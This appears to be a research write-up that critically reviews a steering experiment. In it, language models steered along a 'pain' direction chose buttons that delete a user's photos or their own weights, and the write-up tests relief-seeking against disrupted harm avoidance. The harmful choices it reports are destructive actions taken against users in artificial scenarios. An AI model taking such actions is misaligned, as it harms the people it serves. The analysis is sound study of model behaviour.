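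Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter model never chose to delete the photos. Under pain steering it did so in 55% of first choices, compared with 15% under random directions of the same length.

The experiment also had a sham condition. Pressing the relief button turned the steering off in one group of trials and did nothing in the other, and the model received only the word "Done" in both. On the harmful buttons, the two larger models pressed again in 24% to 72% of trials after real relief and in 88% to 97% after sham relief. This suggests that they pressed again partly because the steering was still on.

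The first version of the paper presented the task as a test of whether models give something up for relief, and the press adopted that reading. McRae (2026), in *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away*, reported that models would harm users to ease their own distress. Some coverage went further and treated the study as evidence that models feel pain. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *What the 'AI Torture Chamber' Debate Got Wrong About the Research* that the paper doesn't claim this.

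### Taking the promise away

The relief interpretation failed several tests. In one, Tagliabue and colleagues replaced the pain direction with random directions, and the sham comparison gave nearly the same result. In the 32B model, the difference between sham and real relief was 58 percentage points with the pain direction and 52 with random ones. A random direction has no pain to relieve, so the model was apparently affected by whether any steering was on.

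They also kept the pain direction and changed the description of the harmful button, with the inert switch as the alternative:

| Description | Chosen under pain steering |
|---|---|
| Deletes the photos | 75% |
| Resets your internal state but deletes the photos | 73% |
| Relieves the user's pain but deletes the photos | 62% |
| Relieves your pain but deletes the photos | 55% |

The model chose the button most often when it got nothing in return. Even when the relief button was harmless, the steered model pressed it in only 56% of trials, compared with 86% without steering and 81% under random directions.

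When neither button had a description, the first choices were close to even, at 47% with pain steering and 52% without steering. The unsteered model almost never made the harmful choices, so they require both the steering and a description of harm.

Other tests, which did not mention relief, found no relief-seeking. In one, the model could press a button that slightly reduced the steering each time, but it was not told what the button did. It pressed the button on 4.2 of 10 turns when steered with the pain direction, 4.7 with a random direction and 5.0 with no steering. This is weak evidence against relief-seeking, because earlier tokens stayed steered after each press and the model may not have detected the change.

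They also tried the reset tool from Berg and Kaiser's experiment on the same OLMo-2-32B model. The model used the tool on 2% to 5% of turns under pain steering, compared with 7% to 9% under random directions. It had used the tool much more often under Berg and Kaiser's negative direction, so the tool can reveal a tendency to remove steering, at least for some directions.

Tagliabue and colleagues now conclude that the direction disrupts the avoidance of harm and that the choices don't depend on relief. They report that Allchin, Allchin and Allchin independently replicated and extended the two-button experiment and reached the same conclusion.

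### Random, fear and sadness directions

Steering could disrupt harm avoidance in general, so the comparison directions matter. The table shows how often the fine-tuned 32B model chose the first option:

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
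| Delete the photos or turn on a desk lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a desk lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the photos or delete spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Give a false answer or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The fear direction had little effect. It shares much of its content with other unpleasant states, so this is good evidence against general unpleasantness as the explanation.

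Tagliabue and colleagues first pooled ten random directions for the comparison and tested the difference across scenarios. For the photos button with relief, the p-value was below 0.0001. But that test shows only that the difference would probably recur in new scenarios, so they ran 100 random directions to see whether it would also recur with new directions.

Across the five harmful buttons that also promised relief, 22 of the 100 random directions matched or exceeded the pain direction, so by the formula given earlier, p = 23/101, or 0.23. The result was much stronger for four comparisons without a promise of relief, including the photos against the lamp. In these, the pain direction produced harmful choices in 76% to 94% of trials, while a typical random direction did so in 5% to 21%. At most 5 of the 100 random directions matched the pain direction in any one comparison, so p is at most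 0.06 for each.

Sadness is the hardest comparison. The sadness direction had nearly as much effect as the pain direction when the alternative did nothing, but much less when the alternative was a lamp. Tagliabue and colleagues take this as evidence that the two states are distinct. The directions clearly have different effects, but the difference may be due more to the lamp than to harm.

We can give each button a score, with 0 for the inert switch, and assume that the log-odds of choosing one button over another equal the difference between their scores. Under the pain direction, the photos button is chosen over the switch 75% of the time, so its score is 1.1. It is chosen over the lamp 83% of the time, so the lamp's score is −0.5. Under the sadness direction, the photos button scores 0.4 and the lamp 2.6. The two directions therefore differ by 0.7 on the harmful photos button and by about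 3 on the lamp.

These scores are rough. The photos button had slightly different wording in the two comparisons, and the lamp scored only 0.9 under sadness in the choices about the model's own weights, though it still accounts for most of the difference there. This fits with pain steering making the model less likely than usual to turn on the lamp or send the user a compliment. Having the model choose between the lamp and the inert switch under sadness would test the explanation directly.

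### "Better" and "worse"

Tagliabue and colleagues checked whether frequent harmful choices meant that the steered model preferred harm. They asked which of two buttons would be "better" to press and, separately, which would be "worse", using four pairs with one harmful button each. The unsteered model always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse.

A model that preferred harm should give the reverse answers, but the steered 32B model never did. On 52% of prompts it named the harmful button for both questions, which no consistent ranking of the two buttons can produce. Steering apparently made it more likely to name that button whatever the question. As with the answer letters in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a direction can make a response more likely without representing the judgement that the response is supposed to express.

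The steered model could still follow questions in general. It was right 99.6% of the time on 130 simple questions with two options, and its score on a set of factual questions barely changed.

"Disrupted harm avoidance" describes the button choices well, but the steered model almost never chose to give a false answer, so steering did not disrupt its avoidance of every kind of harm. Steering may instead have made it more likely to choose buttons whose descriptions mention destruction. A button that "protects the user's photos from permanent deletion" would help to separate these explanations, because it has similar words and the opposite effect. If the steered model chose that button too, the description's vocabulary would be a better explanation than the harm.

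There is also little evidence that the direction does this without steering. Tagliabue and colleagues took 140 conversations in which users insulted or gaslit the model, which normally rathe model's score on the direction. They offered the model the harmful button without adding any vector, and it chose the button in none of 560 first choices. Removing the direction also left replies to hostile messages essentially unchanged in 24 of 25 models, but this is hard to interpret because the models showed little distress in those replies to begin with.

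### Fine-tuning, strength and button order

The released models mostly answered questions about their state by denying that an AI has feelings, and the largest pressed a button in only about one trial in ten. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 1,684 examples to remove the denials, and used the fine-tuned models in the button experiments. The examples mentioned neither buttons nor pain, but the training could still have made the models more willing to act as if they were suffering.

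Ferrara tested this by running the choice between the photos and the lamp with and without the fine-tuning:

| Model | Deletes the photos under pain | Under sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned | 83.4% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, released | 80.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 44.3% | 19.8% |

The effect therefore does not require the fine-tuning. But all these models belong to one family, and nobody has yet shown that models from another family make the harmful choices.

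Steering strength and button order are more serious problems. At half the usual strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model. At the usual strength, the fine-tuned 32B model chose the photos button over the inert switch 95% of the time when the prompt listed the photos button first. The average across both orders was 75%, so the rate must have been about 55% when the photos button came second. At one and a half times the usual strength, the order effect reversed, and the model chose the photos button 40% of the time when it came first and 71% when it came second.

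Ferrara found an even larger order effect in the released 32B model when the harmful button also offered relief. The model chose to delete the photos in 92% of trials when that button came first and 16% when it came second. Averaging over both orders keeps position from favouring one button, but the choice still depends on position. A large part of the steered effect in that experiment was a shift towards the first option.

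### Does the model report the state?

To test whether models could tell that the direction was active, Ferrara also steered them while they did neutral tasks, then switched the steering off and asked whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. A linear probe on the activations just before the report distinguished pain steering from sadness steering with 98% to 100% accuracy in every model tested. That accuracy is weak evidence that models represent pain, because Ferrara had added two different vectors and the probe only had to distinguish them.

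In another condition, the steering stayed on during the question and the answer. At about the usual strength, the models still named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At two and a half times that strength, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 37.8% of its reports. It named pain at nearly the same rate, 38.3%, when Ferrara asked the same steered model about the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else, so the 37.8% rate doesn't by itself show that the model was describing its own state.
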